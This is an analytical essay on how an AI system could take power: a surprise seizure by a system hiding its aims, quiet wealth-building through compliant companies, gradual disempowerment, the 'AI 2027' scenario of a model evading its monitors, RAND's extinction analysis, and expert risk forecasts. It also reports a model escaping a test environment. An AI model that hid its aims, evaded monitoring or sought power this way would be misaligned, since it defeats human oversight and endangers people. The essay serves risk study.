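In a sudden seizure of power, an AI system would hide its aims until it was ready, then take over or disable computers, communications and weapons before anyone could organise a response. Surprise would help it greatly, because people who don't know they are in a conflict can't use their advantages. But the system would have to win almost everywhere at once. Its own computers would also need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an attack that stopped people from supplying these would eventually stop the system too, unless it already had robots to do the work.

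Armed forces have spent decades preparing for surprise attacks by each other. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that a country with a superintelligence could destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such an attack, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, the attack would be harder still for an AI system acting alone, which would start without a country's ships and satellites.

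Governments are less prepared for an attack by AI itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about a "robot insurgency" at RAND, an American research organisation. In four runs, participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They most wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. The exercise suggests what a government would most lack, but it can't show who would win, because people invented the machines' moves.

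A government can act quickly against an AI system while a company still controls the computers it runs on. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Such an order works only if someone can carry it out, so it would not stop a copy of a model running on computers that nobody had identified.

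### Slow accumulation

An AI system could instead earn money, invest it, hire people and pay for political campaigns. None of this has to be illegal or alarming, and the system could wait until it had powerful allies before doing anything people would organise against.

Building a fortune would also take an AI system a long time. If it began with $1 million and doubled its money every year, it would need 20 years to reach $1 trillion, which is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. Hardly any investor has kept up such a rate, and AI agents have not yet shown that they can run a café at a profit. Money also leaves records. Banks ask who owns an account, tax offices ask where the income came from, and courts can freeze the money.

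But the system wouldn't have to buy everything. Companies influence laws with far less than $1 trillion, and an AI system could work through a company whose owners were satisfied with their profits and didn't ask many questions. The owners would have a reason to protect the system from the authorities.

### Power that people hand over

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. They observe that the economy, the state and culture serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread only if people like them. As AI takes over these roles, these institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

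Suppose an AI system judges loan applications better than a bank's staff do. A bank that still has a person check every loan spends more and answers customers more slowly than its competitors, so it drops the checks. Each decision of this kind is sensible, but after ten years nobody on the staff may know how to run the bank without the system.

Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce one another. Voters might demand laws to protect their jobs, but companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby against those laws. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less to fear from angry voters.

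The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "accumulative" AI risks from a "decisive" takeover. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, she sees "no inherent reason" to think this less likely than a decisive takeover. That is a good reason to study the possibility, but it isn't evidence that it will happen.

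People don't always lose power when they delegate. An airline passenger lets a pilot fly the plane and can choose another airline next time. Citizens could keep their votes and own shares in AI companies. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which requires few workers, and its government still answers to voters. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and several oil-rich monarchies have remained monarchies.

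If people lost power to AI systems gradually, organised opposition might never form, since there would be no attack to resist and many people would be benefiting. But people would have years to notice. The danger depends on whether they could still take power back once they wanted to.

### "AI 2027" as a worked case

The forecast "AI 2027" combines all these routes. Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three coauthors wrote it with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the ending that goes badly for humanity, an American company races a Chinese rival. A good deal has to go right for the AI system at every stage:

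| Stage | What has to go right for the AI system |
|---|---|
| AI automates research at the American company | Shortages of chips and slow experiments don't hold it up for long |
| A new system, Agent-4, turns out to have aims its makers didn't intend | Researchers find warning signs, but a committee votes to keep using it because the Chinese rival is close behind |
| Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims | Neither people nor the weaker AI systems that monitor it stop the project |
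| Officials and companies come to rely on Agent-5 | They give it wide authority, and factories build enough robots to run an economy without people |
| Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone | The Chinese system prefers a deal to exposing its rival, and no surviving group of people can fight back |

Pinker discusses the story under the heading "Really? Really?" Before the end, AI in the story has cured most diseases and ended poverty, and the Dow Jones index has passed one million, which he calculates is about 20 times its present value.

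Pinker also points out that when he wrote, in November 2026, the year in the title was about six weeks away. He acknowledges, though, that the authors had called 2027 only the single most likely year and put their medians somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every later year a little less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come after it.

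Pinker's older objections are more serious. In *Enlightenment Now* he imagined a malevolent, all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and advised people not to build one. He also objected to stringing together dubious assumptions, and that objection applies to every row of the table, since people could refuse to cooperate at each stage.

AI 2027 offers a fairly good answer to the advice not to build a Doomsday Computer. Nobody in the scenario decides to build one. People build a very useful system and keep using it because they are afraid of what a rival will do if they stop. In a second ending, the committee votes the other way, and the company isolates Agent-4, brings in outside experts and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humans stay in control, although a small group of them ends up with enormous power. AI 2027 therefore suggests that organised opposition can succeed,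 but only if it comes early.

The story's last stage is the least convincing, because it requires two rival systems to trust each other and an attack to work almost perfectly the first time. But the story would end badly even without that stage, because people would already have lost the power to object once they had given Agent-5 control of the factories and the armed forces.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

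Michael Vermeer examined that last stage with two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, in their 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Extinction meant the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation didn't count.

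The team first considered nuclear war. It thinks some people would survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because humans are so numerous and widespread. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to make all farmland radioactive.

The team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than 8,000. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill those people in some other way.

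The team concluded that warming from carbon dioxide alone would not cause human extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI system would need hundreds of millions of tons of them and would have to hide the industry producing them from international monitors.

The team found that an AI system would need four things to succeed in any of these ways:

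- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the weapons or factories involved
- the ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died

Vermeer considers human extinction very hard to bring about but "not absurd", and thinks someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring of disease. These measures would help protect people whether or not the attacker was an AI.

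The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI system that took control without killing everyone could then take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals. The group also objects that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND examined.

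The distinction between killing people and controlling them makes RAND's result much less comforting, because a system that meets only some of the four conditions might still start a nuclear war or rule the survivors. But the Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy the country. Bombing alone can't do the work of an occupation, such as collecting taxes and guarding railway stations. The Dutch also had allies who freed them five years later, and people under a worldwide AI government would have none.

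A reader of the reply asked for a concrete example of how an AI system would overcome human opposition. The author answered that a ruler can order part of a population to harm the rest, as rulers have done in many genocides. This explains what might happen after a takeover, but the reader's question was fair because the answer doesn't explain how the system would become the ruler.

### Bargaining, coexistence and rival machines

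Even a system that could win a war might prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon started from the observation that fighting destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer. Suppose people and an AI system disagree over resources worth 100. The system has a 70% chance of winning everything, and a war would cost each side 10. On average, then, fighting gives the two sides

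AI system: 0.70 × 100 − 10 = 60

people: 0.30 × 100 − 10 = 20

Any agreement that gives the system between 60 and 80 is better for both than war.

Suppose an AI system and people are in dispute over something worth 100, the system has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The system would expect 60 from a war and people would expect 20, so both could do better by agreeing on a split. Wars happen anyway, for two reasons. First, people might overestimate their chances. If they wrongly believed that they had a 60% chance of winning, they would expect 50 from a war, and no division of 100 could give them 50 and the system 60. Second, people might doubt that an agreement would last. If they expected the system's chance of winning to rise to 95% next year, it would then demand at least 85 and leave them at most 15, so they would do better to fight now for an expected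 20. An AI system that kept improving would create this second problem constantly, though it might also find ways to make promises that others could verify.

Bargaining also protects people only to the extent that they can make fighting damaging to the system. If the two sides were dividing 100 units of resources, and the system had a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose only 1 unit by fighting it, people could expect to keep at most 2 units. They might be able to live on that, but they would have little power left to make decisions.

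Some people find comfort in how humans treat weaker species. We look after honeybees because they pollinate crops, keep away from jellyfish and mostly ignore plankton. An AI system might similarly find people useful, avoid them or take no interest in them. Greater ability would make conquest easier, but also cooperation and avoidance, so we can't assume a stronger system would be more likely to attack.

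This shows that a misaligned system might leave people alone, but not that it probably would. People could stop being useful, as horses did, or lose their land, as gorillas did.

Rival AI systems could give people more protection. Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as intelligent as any system that tries to manipulate them, and thinks these assistants will block manipulation the way spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) takes these arguments from his interview on the Lex Fridman podcast.

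Spam filters are a fair comparison, since spammers have never won, although some spam always gets through. LeCun's argument is strongest if many companies have systems of similar ability and those systems serve their users. It is weaker if the systems share the same flaws, or if they can gain more by cooperating with each other than with people. Similarly, the European powers that met in Berlin in 1884 were rivals, but they agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa without inviting any African rulers.

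### How far experts differ

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were all experts on the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and tried to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their final median forecasts:

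| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly that AI would outthink people at most work, but their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their forecasts of severe harm over 1,000 years were not far apart, but severe harm includes a major fall in population or in people's reported well-being as well as extinction.

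The sceptics started at 0.10% and the worried group at 25%, and eight weeks of discussion changed little. Many participants said that any movement had not come from the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. The sceptics reasoned from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

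*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, found opinions between these extremes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put three versions of a question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, to different researchers:

| Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Mean |
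|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The last row is odd, since losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, and it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but the result suggests that naming a specific danger makes it seem more likely.

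The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. Only about one in seven answered, and nobody knows whether the rest are less worried. About 68% of those who answered thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

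Newer forecasts depend heavily on the speed of progress. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. These figures include misuse and accidents as well as takeovers. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments into action before so many people died.

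### What would change their minds

The participants in the 2023 study looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. They would worry more if AI systems sought power in harmful ways, or if someone developed new lethal technologies. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research.

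One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. If nobody had found this by 2030, the worried group would be less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 is a partial example of what the sceptics wanted to see, but it did not try to keep itself running against its makers' wishes.

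In an earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*, so past accuracy doesn't settle which group deserves more trust. Both groups underestimated AI progress. That should make the sceptics less confident that powerful AI is far off, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control such AI.

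To find the sources of disagreement about AI, Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasons behind them, from podcast interviews. The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The speakers disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it. They rarely disagreed about present facts, and on extinction they mostly shared the same values.

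LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun thinks AI will develop gradually and people will find countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says people would get no second chance. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and people checked the models' work for only 30 speakers. Still, the result fits the 2023 study, and it means that evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, though the most decisive evidence might be a failed attempt at control.

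### How multiplied steps drive the estimates

The probabilities of the five stages in "AI 2027" multiply, like those of the four claims in the chain. Someone who gives each stage an 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole story about a 33% chance. Halving the chance of each stage to 40% makes the final estimate 32 times lower, at about 1%.

In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued against Yudkowsky and Soares that even if each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is only 59%. A commenter objected that errors in the five estimates would probably be linked, so the blogger shouldn't multiply the estimates as if they were independent.

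The objection can matter a great deal. Suppose we don't know whether the AI system will be vastly more capable than people or only somewhat more capable, and think both equally likely. A vastly more capable system has a 75% chance at each stage, and the other has a 5% chance. The average is 40%, which seems to lead to 1% for all five stages. The correct answer is

½ × 0.75⁵ + ½ × 0.05⁵ = 12%

The true figure is so much higher because a system that succeeds at the first stage is more likely to be the more capable kind, so its chance of success at the second stage is 71%, not 40%. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct, but only if each probability is calculated given what has already happened.

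*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* discusses a related complaint, that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. The blogger responds that he did assume the earlier stages had gone wrong when he estimated the later ones. That is the right method, but people find it hard to follow because it takes effort to imagine a world in which a misaligned superintelligence already exists and judge the next step from there.

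A single story also leaves out the alternatives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone builds a capable system with conflicting aims, and that it then has a 20% chance of success by any one route. With only one route, the danger is 6%. With three independent routes, it is

0.30 × (1 − 0.80³) = 15%

Adding more routes can't raise the total above 30% in this example, because all of them require such a system to exist. The gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require one, so it would add to the total separately.

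The same arithmetic can also support the other side. In a comment on the 2023 study, a reader pointed out that the worried group's own summary began by saying that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If survival required five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, people would have only a 33% chance of surviving. Which calculation applies depends on what happens if nobody does anything special. An AI system that tries to seize power has to succeed at every stage, while people need to stop it only once. But if people are gradually losing power through ordinary competition, they have to succeed repeatedly to survive.
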